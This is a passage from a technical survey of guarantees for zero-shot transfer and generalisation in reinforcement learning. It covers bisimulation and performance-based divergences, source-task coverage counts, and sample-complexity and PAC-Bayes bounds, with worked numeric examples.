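According to *MICo* (2021), the number of operations needed to compute the metric within one task grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of states, times the number of actions. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, ignoring other factors. Comparing two tasks directly takes somewhat less computation than merging them into one large task, because it skips the distances within each task.

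The computation also needs the transition probabilities of both tasks. If these have to be estimated from samples, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity* gives a sufficient number. For its random tasks with γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1, an error of 1 on a value scale of 10 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6 million samples of every action in every state, or 600 million per task, even though each task has only 20 states. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but anyone with that much data from the target could train on it directly.

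The bisimulation metric is also a worst-case measure, because it takes a maximum over all actions. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used the metric to choose which actions to carry over from a small task to a larger one, and found it too pessimistic. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) attributes this pessimism to actions that no sensible agent would take. For example, two warehouses may be the same for a careful robot but far apart under this metric because driving into a shelf has different consequences in each.

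The 2019 paper's alternative compares states only under the actions of one given policy. This distance bounds the difference in that policy's value and is much easier to compute. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that needs roughly as much computation as one standard transport calculation per pair of states. But the distance limits only that policy's transfer loss, not its regret.

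### Tasks that mirror each other

Suppose a robot learns to push a box from the left end of a table to the right, and its target task is to push the box from right to left. A state-by-state comparison puts the tasks far apart because their rewards are at opposite ends of the table. But the tasks are mirror images, so swapping left and right turns a good policy for one into a good policy for the other.

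In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden match actions by their effects instead of their names. They prove that the resulting distance bounds differences in optimal value more tightly than ordinary bisimulation does. The two-task metric in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity* can match actions in the same way. If each state is paired with its mirror image, the distance between the box tasks is 0, and a perfect source policy has no regret on the target.

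This guarantee applies to a robot that views the table in a mirror and reverses its pushes. Someone has to know about the symmetry and build it into the robot before deployment. The original policy would push the box further to the right and earn nothing. A distance of 0 is correct for the translated policy, but a large distance is a better guide to the loss of the policy the robot actually has.

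### The loss depends on the direction

Cho and colleagues avoid comparing dynamics at all and compare performance. Training can produce different policies from the same source task, for example with different random seeds, so they consider a whole set Π. The signed divergence from source S to target T is the largest transfer loss in that set:

D(S; T) = max over π in Π of [J(S, π) − J(T, π)].

The largest drop in score from source to target over a set of policies is negative if every policy in the set does better on the target. Unreachable states and background static don't affect it, because neither changes a score. It also applies to policies that receive the context as an input, which the simulation lemma can't handle. For the box tasks, it is large if the policies don't exploit the symmetry, and adding mirrored policies to the set does not reduce it, because the maximum still includes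 the original ones.

Unlike the distances discussed so far, the signed divergence can change when the two environments are swapped. In Cho and colleagues' example, an episode is a single choice between actions A and B.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 8 |

Let Π contain the policy that always chooses A and the one that always chooses B. From task 1 to task 2, A loses 5 points and B gains 8, so the divergence is 5. From task 2 to task 1, A gains 5 and B loses 8, so the divergence is 8. If a designer can tolerate a loss of 6, training on task 1 for use on task 2 is acceptable, but the reverse is not. A symmetric distance cannot show this difference because it has the same value in both directions. The simulation lemma bounds the loss at 8 in both directions, since the largest difference in reward is 8.

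The regrets are even further apart. An agent trained on task 1 chooses A and earns 5 on task 2, where the best score is 8, so its regret is 3. An agent trained on task 2 chooses B and earns 0 on task 1, where the best score is 10, so its regret is 10.

Cho and colleagues' regret bound, mentioned earlier, adds the divergences in both directions. Let J*(S) and J*(T) be the best scores in Π on each task. Any policy π′ in the set scores at most D(T; S) more on the target than on the source, so J*(T) ≤ J*(S) + D(T; S). The deployed policy π scores at least J(S, π) − D(S; T) on the target. Subtracting gives

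regret on T ≤ regret on S + D(S; T) + D(T; S).

In the example, the sum is 5 + 8 = 13 in either direction, which is a vacuous bound because no regret can exceed 10. For transfer from task 1 to task 2, all 10 points of excess come from one step of the proof. That step uses only the fact that no policy scores more than 10 on task 1, but B, the best policy on task 2, scores 0 there.

The result also depends on which policies are in the set Π. If Π contained only A, the divergences would be 5 and −5, and the bound would be 0. This is correct, since A has no regret compared with itself, but it leaves out the 3 points that B would gain on task 2. A larger set makes the comparison more meaningful but usually weakens the bound. If Π contains every possible policy, the divergences again include the worst case over all behaviour, which is what makes the simulation lemma pessimistic.

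### What a measured loss costs

Performance-based measures are tighter because they include only the differences that change a score, but they require trials on the target. For a finite set of policies, Cho and colleagues need an accurate score for each policy on each target. If we know only that CartPole scores lie between 0 and 500, their formula requires about 4,600 episodes to estimate one policy's mean score to within 10 points with 95% confidence. That is fewer than the 6,000 trials needed to check one action in one state for the simulation lemma, and it doesn't grow with the number of states. However, Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot generalisation rules out trials on the target.

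Choosing between policies may take less knowledge of the target than predicting their scores. If a simulator overstates every policy's value by 50 points, each policy has a large transfer loss, but the best policy in the simulator is still the best in the target. Ariq and Ahmad derive this by applying their formula to two policies and subtracting one result from the other, which cancels any error the policies share. They also trained 45 policies on each of two simulated locomotion tasks, running and walking, and ranked them with a learned model of each task. Agreement between the model's ranking and the true ranking was 0.96 for running and 0.80 for walking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

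Such rankings are useful, but they don't guarantee a good choice. On the walking task, the regret from picking the policy the model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 of the score range as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. A larger pool is more likely to include a policy that the model overrates. Ariq and Ahmad ran up to 64 real episodes per selection to certify the choice. Even with all 64, their confidence intervals settled only 13% of the selections on the running task and none on the walking task.

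A measured divergence also covers only the tested targets. Cho and colleagues point out that no finite number of trials can bound the loss on all the remaining targets without some assumption about how quickly performance changes from one target to another.

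## Which source tasks, and how many, cover a family of targets?

When an agent has trained on several source tasks, the one nearest the target gives the strongest guarantee. Hidaoui and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a single policy trained on all the sources. They assume a distance between tasks such that any one policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance. They also assume that the trained policy's regret is at most ε_train on every source task. If the nearest source is at distance r from the target, then

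zero-shot regret ≤ ε_train + 2Lr.

The proof splits the regret into the same three differences as the bound for one source, with the nearest source as S. Two of them compare one policy on two tasks at distance r, so each is at most Lr. The third compares how the target's best policy and the trained policy perform on S. The target's best policy can't do better on S than S's own best policy, and the trained policy is within ε_train of that, so this difference is at most ε_train.

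Suppose a CartPole policy's score changes by at most 200 points per metre of pole length, and an agent trained on poles of 0.5 and 1 metre scores within 15 points of the best on both. For a pole of 0.8 metres, the nearest source is 0.2 metres away, so the regret is at most 15 + 2 × 200 × 0.2 = 95 points. Adding a source at 0.75 metres reduces the bound to 35 points, provided the agent is still within 15 points of the best on all three sources. A larger network could reduce the 15-point term but not the term that depends on distance.

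That proviso matters because one network has to do well on every source, and adding a source can make this harder. When Hidaoui and colleagues increased the number of source tasks in a simulated warehouse from one to eight, scores on the source tasks fell but scores on the targets rose. A designer can avoid the conflict by training a separate policy for each source and deploying the one whose source is nearest the target. The same proof applies, with ε_train as the largest regret of any policy on its own source. But choosing the policy requires knowing the target's context.

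The bound's usefulness depends on L. Hidaoui and colleagues show that L can be derived from the simulation lemma, but the nearest-source bound then has the same weakness as the lemma. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance term is 19,800 times the total variation distance between the tasks' transitions. No value exceeds 100, so the bound is vacuous once the nearest source's distance from the target is more than about 0.005. They also warn that there may be no useful L for task families whose structure changes abruptly.

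### From a distance to a count

Suppose a context has one parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a policy loses 500 points per unit of distance from its source task in either direction. If the designer tolerates a transfer loss of 25 points, each source covers 0.05 on either side, an interval of length 0.1, so ten sources are enough. Halving the tolerance doubles the number to twenty.

Now suppose there are three such parameters, say pole length, pole mass and cart mass, and the loss is 500 points per unit of straight-line distance. Each source covers a ball of radius 0.05, which fills about 1/1,910 of the cube of possible contexts. Covering the cube takes more than 1,910 sources, because balls can't fill a cube without overlapping. A grid of 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 sources is enough. Halving the tolerance multiplies the lower bound of 1,910 by eight, to about 15,300.

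If the tolerance is ε and the loss per unit of distance is L, a source covers a ball of radius ε/L. With d parameters, the volume of that ball is proportional to (ε/L)^d, so the number of sources grows like (L/ε)^d. Limiting the regret takes more sources, because the factor of 2 in the nearest-source bound halves the radius and so multiplies the count by 2^d, which is 2 for one parameter and 8 for three. Guarantees for randomly drawn sources avoid this count because they limit only the average loss. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), a study of robot policies moved from simulation to hardware, points out that the number of contexts needed for a proper test also grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

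*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of cover for a learning agent. In its motivating example, medical treatment, the context is a patient's baseline measurements. The algorithm divides the contexts into small balls and pools the data from all patients in a ball as if they were identical. It keeps learning after deployment, so the result isn't a zero-shot guarantee, but the bound on the number of patients treated poorly grows at least in proportion to the number of balls. Suppose treatment lasts 100 steps, the permitted error is 0.1 in average reward per step, and the next-state distributions change by at most 1 in L1 distance per unit of context. Each ball then has a radius of 0.000125, so the cover needs 4,000 balls for one parameter and more than 120 billion for three.

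Modi and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable for any algorithm when smoothness is the only assumption. They place contexts far enough apart that the best action at each one can be set independently without violating smoothness. Learning the best action for one patient then gives no information about the others, and the number of such contexts grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The spacing in this lower bound doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, whereas the radius of the algorithm's balls does, so the number actually required may be far below 120 billion.

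Knowing more about the tasks can greatly reduce the count. In *Suboptimal coverings for continuous spaces of control tasks*, Preiss and Sukhatme (2021) studied systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, where only the actuator's strength varies. They counted the policies needed so that, at every strength, at least one has a cost within a fixed multiple of the optimum. For a simple unstable system with a one-dimensional state, and a multiple of at least 1.5, the count grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the strongest and weakest actuators, because each policy works over a range of strengths with a constant ratio between its ends. If that ratio were 2, ten policies would cover a thousandfold range, while equal intervals narrow enough for the weakest actuators would require about a thousand. But no finite set of policies is enough if the strength can be arbitrarily close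 to zero.

Fewer sources are also needed if each one covers more targets. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) train an agent in a single context but assume that it can also observe how each next state and reward would change with the context. Their method uses these derivatives to approximate what would have happened in a nearby context, such as one with a slightly longer pole, and the agent trains on this data too. They prove that the resulting error in estimated values grows with the square of the distance between contexts. If the loss in the earlier example were 500 times the squared distance, each source would cover a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.05. Three sources would then be enough for one parameter, and 64 for three parameters.

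That theorem's conditions are strict, however. Suppose the next state changes by at most one unit per unit change in the current state and action, and the policy's action changes by at most one unit per unit change in the state. Even then, the theorem requires γ to be below one half, which means an effective horizon of less than two steps. It therefore can't explain the method's good results in experiments with longer horizons.

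### Covering tasks with measured losses

Balls of equal size are wasteful if performance is sensitive to some changes of context and not to others. Cho and colleagues therefore use the signed divergence from a source to a target, which is the largest transfer loss among the source's policies. Each source's tolerance set contains every target for which this divergence is at most ε. They define the task-space complexity as the smallest number of sources whose tolerance sets together contain every task.

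Covering a family with a small number of source tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the policies are good. A policy that drops the pole after 200 steps on every cart has no transfer loss, so its source task covers the whole family by itself.

Finding the smallest number of sources is a set cover problem, and no known method solves every large set cover problem exactly in a reasonable time. The usual approximation is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the source covering the most tasks not yet covered. Suppose there are six pole lengths, and three possible sources cover lengths 1–3, 4–6 and 2–5. The greedy method picks the source for 2–5 first and then has to add both of the others, although those two alone would have been enough. For N tasks, it never uses more than ln N + 1 times the smallest possible number of sources. That factor is about 7 for 400 tasks and about 10 for 10,000.

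Cho and colleagues tested this on two systems with two parameters each. One is a mass on a spring with a damper. They varied the stiffness and damping to get 10,000 tasks, and for each source they added random noise to the optimal controller to produce a set of 30 controllers. The other is CartPole, with 400 combinations of pole length (0.25 to 5 metres) and cart mass (0.5 to 10 kilograms). They trained five policies on each combination, gave every policy the length and mass as inputs, and tolerated a loss of 100 points.

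The greedy method needed far fewer sources when it used the exact tolerance sets on the grid than when it replaced them with balls.

| What each source counts as covered | Spring-damper sources | CartPole sources |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tolerance set | 4 | 31 |
| Largest ball within the tolerance, up to a maximum radius | 40 | 95 |
| Ball based on the steepest measured loss | 113 | 178 |
| Ball based on an estimate of the steepest loss, plus a 10% margin | 139 | 229 |

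Most of the excess comes from replacing the tolerance sets with balls and then sizing them by the steepest loss. A ball has to stop at the nearest target that exceeds the tolerance, even if the source covers more distant targets in other directions. For one plotted CartPole source, the tolerance set extends much further along the cart-mass axis than the ball. The maximum radius also matters because it excludes all distant targets. On CartPole it was 1, with a metre of pole length counted as equal to a kilogram of cart mass, so no ball could extend more than a kilogram in either direction along the cart-mass axis.

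Using the steepest loss shrinks the balls further. Suppose a policy loses 30 points when the context moves by 0.25 and nothing more after that. Its steepest loss is 120 points per unit, so the formula gives a radius of 100/120 = 0.83, although the policy's loss stays within the tolerance at every target. Estimating the steepest loss with the margin, instead of measuring it, adds only 23% on the spring-damper and 29% on CartPole, so better estimates would help little.

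Even with the estimated balls, greedy selection needed fewer sources than random selection, which needed about 296 on the spring-damper and 290 on CartPole. The estimated balls were mostly reliable. Cho and colleagues tested contexts between the grid points, and all 2,780 on the spring-damper were within the tolerance, as were 4,557 of 4,580 on CartPole. The worst CartPole loss was 137 points.

Their theory also includes a lower bound on the number of sources, which grows like 1/ε^d, as the upper bound does. The lower bound requires the loss to grow in every direction from every source. One policy normally can't satisfy this, because if its score falls as the pole gets longer, it usually rises as the pole gets shorter. A set of policies can if, in every direction, at least one of them gets worse, but with d parameters this takes at least d + 1 policies. The bound did not apply to the spring-damper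 even with 30 controllers, because at each of the 139 selected sources there was a direction in which all 30 improved. On CartPole, the measured loss grew in every direction at only 54% of the sources, but the bound requires this at every source.

So neither system has been proven to need a number of sources that grows like 1/ε². Four sources were enough for 10,000 spring-damper tasks, which suggests that the volume argument can greatly overstate the difficulty of a real family. But a controller may improve simply because the target is easier. The four sources limit the transfer loss, while the regret on easier targets may still be large.

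### Choosing sources before training on them

Greedy selection needs the tolerance set of every candidate, so the designer has to train on every candidate first. In the CartPole experiment, this meant training 2,000 policies to deploy 31. Calculating the exact tolerance sets also required running each policy on all 400 tasks. The method reduces the number of policies to store and deploy, but it doesn't reduce training.

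Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, choose each source task before training on it. They predict how well training would go on an untried source by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to the scores of the policies trained so far. They assume that the transfer loss is proportional to the difference in context between source and target.

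For each candidate source, the method predicts the new policy's score on every target and counts any improvement over the best existing policy. It then trains on the candidate with the largest average improvement. Suppose scores fall by 500 points per unit of context between source and target, and an existing policy trained at 0.2 scores 450 there. A candidate at 0.7 also has a predicted score of 450 at its own context. On a target at 0.7, the existing policy should score 200, so the candidate adds 250 points. On a target at 0.4, the candidate adds nothing because it should score 300 and the existing policy 350. The method also adds a bonus for uncertainty, which favors candidates whose scores are harder to predict.

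They tested the method on 10 families of traffic-control tasks and 12 families of standard control tasks, including CartPole and simulated walking robots. Only one parameter varied within each family. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Policies trained per family | Traffic | Standard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
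| A separate policy for each task | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| Random sources | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| Model-based transfer learning | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Sources chosen with full knowledge of all scores | 40 to 100 | 0.785 | 0.930 |

The method outperformed both the single policy and the separate policies with up to 30 times less training experience on the traffic tasks and up to 43 times less on the standard ones. But fifteen random sources did almost as well, and model-based selection added only about 0.01 on average, so most of this advantage doesn't come from the choice of sources.

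Surprisingly, policies trained on other tasks did better than policies trained on the target itself. On a simulated running robot with varying friction, policies trained separately on each target averaged 0.67, while policies from randomly chosen source tasks averaged 0.93. This is probably because training is unreliable. If it fails on one task, a policy from a neighbouring task where it succeeded may score higher. In the nearest-source bound, a lower training error can outweigh a small distance between source and target. The comparison also favours the sets of 15 policies because each target is scored with the best policy in the set, and finding that policy takes trials on the target.

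Cho, Li and colleagues prove that the method's choices approach the best available next choice on average as the number of sources grows. This doesn't bound the regret on any particular target. They also acknowledge that the straight line is a rough approximation. It gives the same loss for transfer from one task to another and back, although real losses often differ between the two directions. In *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026) replace the single rule with a detector that uses the pattern of scores in a family to choose between a clustering method and the Gaussian process. They report a combined score on their benchmarks 12.49% higher than the best earlier version's.

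### More tasks, more data or a larger model

With a set of separate policies, someone has to match each target to a policy. Hidaoui and colleagues instead trained one network on all the sources, and it had to infer the task from its observations. They used four simulated environments in which several agents cooperate: robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, agents gather food, agents connect pairs of points on a grid without blocking one another, and soldiers fight a simplified StarCraft battle. The environments had 28 source tasks and 34 targets in total. Many targets were larger than any source. For example, the source warehouses had at most 8 robots, while the target warehouses had 16 or 32.

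The networks learned only from recordings of another agent's training. Hidaoui and colleagues compared three learning methods and divided each score by the final score of the recorded agent, which had trained directly on the same task. They then increased the number of source tasks from one to the full set of 5 to 10.

Target scores rose by a factor of 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the battle, 2.9 on the grid and 1.3 in the food-gathering tasks, for a mean of 3.2. These factors are the largest observed gains, averaged over the three methods. One method got worse at gathering food as the number of source tasks grew. With all the source tasks, the three methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.75 over all the targets, but only between 0.42 and 0.62 in the warehouse.

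Adding a task also adds data, so the warehouse experiments separated the two effects by keeping the set of tasks fixed and increasing the number of recorded episodes fivefold. Scores on the source tasks improved, but scores on the targets levelled off. Enlarging the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved both sets of scores.

The nearest-source bound explains only part of this. With more source tasks, the nearest one can be closer to the target, which fits the gains from variety. More data and a larger network can affect the bound only through ε_train. Both improved the source scores, but only the larger network kept improving the target scores. This difference doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but the bound doesn't explain it.

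Hidaoui and colleagues could not calculate the true distances between their tasks, so they substituted distances based on two numbers per task, such as the number of shelves and the number of robots, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their coverage score is 1 minus the distance from a target to the nearest source. As they added source tasks, coverage rose in all four environments, and so did most target scores. They present this as consistent with the bound.

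The result is consistent, but it would have been whatever the agents learned, because adding a source to a set can never increase the distance to the nearest one. The coverage score therefore can't fall, even if the added task is useless. The two numbers leave out features that may matter, such as the layout of the shelves. L was not measured, and without it the coverage score doesn't predict any particular regret. A warehouse with 8 robots and one with 16 have no starting state in common, so the bound is vacuous for that pair under the worst-case distance.

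A real test would keep the number of source tasks and the amount of data fixed and vary only how close the sources are to the targets. If closeness is what matters, eight source warehouses close to the targets should do better than eight far from them. The targets closest to a source should also have the smallest regret.

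## How many randomly drawn training environments does a guarantee need?

A sampling guarantee depends on how many environments the agent trained on and how many different policies the training could have produced, rather than on the distance to the nearest source. It assumes that the training environments were drawn independently from the target's distribution.

Each training environment counts as one observation, however many episodes the agent runs in it, so a million episodes across ten warehouses still give a sample of ten environments.

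### A finite set of policies

Suppose the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and take a single policy chosen before anyone draws the environments. Its mean value over n sampled environments is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the policy's mean over the whole distribution by more than t is at most

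2 exp(−2nt²).

For 500 environments, a difference of more than 0.061 has a probability of at most 5%.

This doesn't apply to a trained policy, because training selects a policy for doing well on the sample. If there are 1,000 candidates, a few will do unusually well by luck, and training favours them. The remedy is to require the estimates for all the candidates to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of M estimates is off by more than t is at most the sum of the M separate probabilities (the union bound), or 2M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for t gives

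t = √[ln(2M/δ) / (2n)].

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula with episodes in place of environments. With 1,000 policies, 500 environments and 95% confidence, ln(2M/δ) is 10.6, so the training-test gap is at most t, which is about 0.103, or 52 points on CartPole's scale of 500.

The trained policy may also fall short of the policy that is optimal on average. If training finds the policy with the highest mean on the sample, the optimal policy's sample mean can be no higher. Each of these two sample means may be off by up to t, so the shortfall is at most 2t, or about 0.21.

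The gap bound depends much less on the number of policies than on the number of environments. Going from a thousand policies to a million raises the bound only from 0.103 to 0.132. Halving the bound requires four times as many environments, so reducing it to 0.01 for a thousand policies takes about 53,000 environments.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible from one environment to the next. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. If no policy's score has a standard deviation above 0.05, it reduces the bound for 500 environments from 0.10 to about 0.02.

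A designer with extra environments can also avoid the union bound. If the designer freezes the trained policy and then tests it on 500 fresh environments, its test score is within 0.061 of its true mean with 95% confidence, regardless of how many candidates there were. But this test can only certify a finished policy, so the designer can't use it to decide in advance how many environments to train on.

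### From a finite set to a covering number

Most policy classes are infinite, because action probabilities and network weights can vary continuously. However, policies that almost always act alike have almost the same value, so a finite set of representatives is enough. The covering number is the smallest number of representatives needed for every policy in the class to be within a given distance of one of them. Its logarithm replaces ln M.

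Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, use this idea in a theorem about an algorithm called OMERM (Optimistic Model-based Empirical Risk Minimization). They measure the distance between two policies by the largest difference in their action probabilities, summed over actions, at any state and step. For total rewards between 0 and 1, a number of environments of order

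ln(covering number at distance ε/(12H)) / ε²

is enough for a policy whose mean value is within ε of the best on average. The theorem guarantees success with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the algorithm and keeping the best result raises that probability. The standard is "on average" because in some families no memoryless policy is close to optimal in each task.

For a smooth class with d parameters, the logarithm is roughly proportional to d. For a tabular class, which allows any choice of action probabilities at every state and step, it is on the order of HSA, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 steps, 1,000 states and 4 actions, HSA is 400,000. For ε = 0.1, the count is on the order of 40 million environments.

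The finite-class formula gives a similar figure with explicit constants. An episode visits each combination of state and step at most once, so when policies may choose differently at each step, some deterministic policy does as well on average as any random one. There are 4^100,000 deterministic policies here, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 28 million environments. If the designer considers only the 4^1,000 deterministic policies that act the same way at every step, the number of environments needed falls to about 278,000.

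The number of training environments needed must grow to some extent with the number of states. Suppose each environment takes the agent to one of 1,000 equally likely rooms, where it must press one of two buttons. The correct button differs from room to room but is the same in every environment, and pressing it earns 1. After 500 environments, the agent has not seen about 61% of the rooms. If the correct buttons were assigned at random, it can only guess in those rooms, so its expected shortfall is 0.30 whatever the training method. The finite-class formula gives about 15,500 environments to guarantee the same shortfall. Many environments are necessary in this example, but the formula overstates the number by a factor of about 30.

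### How OMERM learns the environments

So far we have assumed that the agent knows each policy's exact value in every sampled environment. In practice it has to learn these values by acting, which OMERM does as follows.

1. Draw the required number of environments.
2. In each one, estimate transition probabilities and rewards from the outcomes recorded so far.
3. Add a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state. The bonus shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there.
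4. Find the single policy with the highest average value over all the environments, using these inflated estimates.
5. Run that policy for one episode in every environment, add the outcomes to the records, and return to step 2.
6. After the planned number of rounds, pick one of the policies used at random and deploy it.

The bonus makes the estimates optimistic. Without it, the agent could abandon a good option after a few bad results. Suppose a corridor is a useful shortcut in most warehouses, but the robot's first few attempts went badly. Plain averages would make the corridor look worthless, so the robot would never try it again and correct the error. With the bonus, a rarely tried corridor keeps a high estimated value until the robot has enough evidence against it.

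The proof also relies on optimism. With high probability, every policy's inflated value is at least its true value. The chosen policy has the highest inflated average, so this average is at least the true average of the best policy. The chosen policy's true average can therefore fall short of the best policy's by at most the amount of its own inflation. If that inflation is large, the policy visits poorly known states, and running it collects data on them and reduces the bonus. Large errors can't persist for many rounds, so a policy picked at random from all the rounds is likely to be good.

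In the worst case, training takes on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in each environment, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example with 1,000 states, this is about 4 trillion episodes in each of 40 million environments. Step 4 is also a difficult optimisation problem, and Ye and colleagues assume that a planning procedure can solve it for the tabular class.

### Bounds based on smoothness

When a robot's states are continuous, they can't be counted, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead assume that small changes have small effects. They first deal with a complication peculiar to reinforcement learning, where changing the policy also changes the distribution of episodes. They draw all of an episode's random numbers, such as the strength of each gust of wind, in advance. Given these numbers, the policy determines the whole episode, and the distribution of the numbers doesn't depend on the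 policy. They call problems that allow this "reparameterizable".

The standard theory of supervised learning then applies, including bounds based on Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how high an average return the best policy in a class can achieve when each of the n episodes' returns is given a random plus or minus sign. A class that can achieve a high signed average for almost any pattern of signs can fit random noise, so its complexity is large. For policies with m parameters, the complexity is of order β√(m/n), where β is the most that the return can change per unit change in the parameters.

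However, β can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Let ν be the most that the next state can change per unit change in the current state, including the effect of the resulting change in the policy's action. A small deviation may then grow by a factor of ν at every step. The next table gives the number of episodes needed to bring β√(m/n) down to 0.1, leaving out the theorem's constant factor, for a ten-parameter policy over about 100 steps. The reward in this task changes by at most 0.01 per unit of state, and the other constants are 1.

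| Growth per step, ν | β | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 83,000 |
| 1.0 | 50.5 | 2.6 million |
| 1.1 | 15,100 | 230 billion |

A pole that is starting to fall is a case where small deviations grow, so the bound is likely to be vacuous for CartPole.

In a simulation with 128 training episodes of 128 steps, the measured gap followed the bound's predictions only weakly. Increasing the network from 65,600 to 1.1 million parameters roughly doubled the gap, from 0.20 to 0.42, while √m rose about fourfold. Making the policy smoother reduced an estimate of its sensitivity 67-fold but reduced the gap only from 0.55 to 0.47. Neither result contradicts the bound, which only limits how large the gap can be. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't explain why very large networks generalise.

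In this bound, n is the number of training episodes. Without an added term for changed dynamics, the bound covers only new episodes in the same environment. It would extend to new environments if the random draw for each episode included the choice of environment. The agent would then have to train on n different environments, and more episodes in an environment it had already seen would not increase n.

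### PAC-Bayes certificates

Bounds based on covering numbers grow with the size of the whole set of policies that training could have produced. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far training moved from a starting guess, so they can be much smaller. The designer chooses a probability distribution over policies, the prior, before seeing any training environments. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior, from which the agent draws its policy at deployment.

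Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply this to robots in new environments. Let the cost of an attempt be between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n environments,

mean cost over the distribution ≤ mean training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, measures how much training changed the distribution. If the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies and the posterior puts all its weight on one, KL is ln 50 = 3.9. If the posterior is instead spread equally over ten of them, KL is 1.6. A prior that already favors the policies training ends up favoring therefore tightens the guarantee. The guarantee holds even with a poor prior, provided the prior doesn't depend on the training environments.

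Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the right-hand side directly. They then compute the final certificate from a sharper version of the inequality, which helps most when failures are rare. Their main example is a simulated ground vehicle that uses a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. They also train a robot arm to grasp objects and a small drone to avoid obstacles. All the certificates in the table hold with 99% confidence.

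| Task and class of policies | Training environments | Certified success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Vehicle, 50 policies | 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| Vehicle, 50 policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Vehicle, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Vehicle, 10 adjustable parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Arm, neural network | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% |
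| Drone, 100 policies | 1,000 simulated | 88.6% | 90% (18 of 20 flights) |

These certificates cover new environments, or new objects for the arm, as long as they come from the training distribution. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for a limited change of distribution. The drone's training environments were simulated, but its test flights took place in a real netted area, so the certificate applies to the flights only if the simulation was accurate. Twenty flights are also too few for a precise comparison, since 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

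The vehicle's certificate is informative with only 100 environments, whereas the tabular bound required millions. The main reason is that the designers had already narrowed the choice to 50 policies that follow the same simple rule, turning away from nearby obstacles, and differ only in two numbers that determine how strongly the vehicle reacts. For a class this small, even the union bound limits the gap to 0.068 with 1,000 environments. The PAC-Bayes certificate is tighter, at 0.033 above the measured failure rate.

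The grasping example is more demanding because it uses a neural network. But training adjusted only the last three layers, on top of a network already trained to recognise images, and the prior favoured grasping each object near its centre. With the same architecture, adding the bound's penalty for moving away from the prior raised the success rate on test objects from about 78% to 82%.

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, apply PAC-Bayes to standard deep reinforcement learning, but their certificate has a narrower scope. It covers new episodes in the environment the agent trained in and says nothing about a different environment. Their bound on the difference between estimated and true value is

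√[R_max² τ (KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²))]

for long episodes, where T is the number of recorded episodes and R_max the largest reward per step. The factor τ is based on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state tells almost nothing about where the episode started. If events early in an episode have lasting effects, τ is large and the bound is weak.

With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, 1,000 episodes, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is 7.2 on a scale of 100 if KL is 100, and 71 if KL is 10,000. KL can easily be this large for a network with many weights, so the training method repeatedly moves the prior toward the current posterior. By the paper's estimate, earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning required data in proportion to the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), while its own bound requires data in proportion to only the first power. At γ = 0.99, these factors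 are 100 million and 100.

Zitouni and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots that learn to run, hop or walk. The certified return rose toward the measured return during training, and performance stayed competitive with the ordinary version of the learning algorithm. However, they had to estimate the mixing time from the data, and the certificate can be false if that estimate is too low. Overestimating the mixing time only makes the certificate looser.

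### Learning from recorded data

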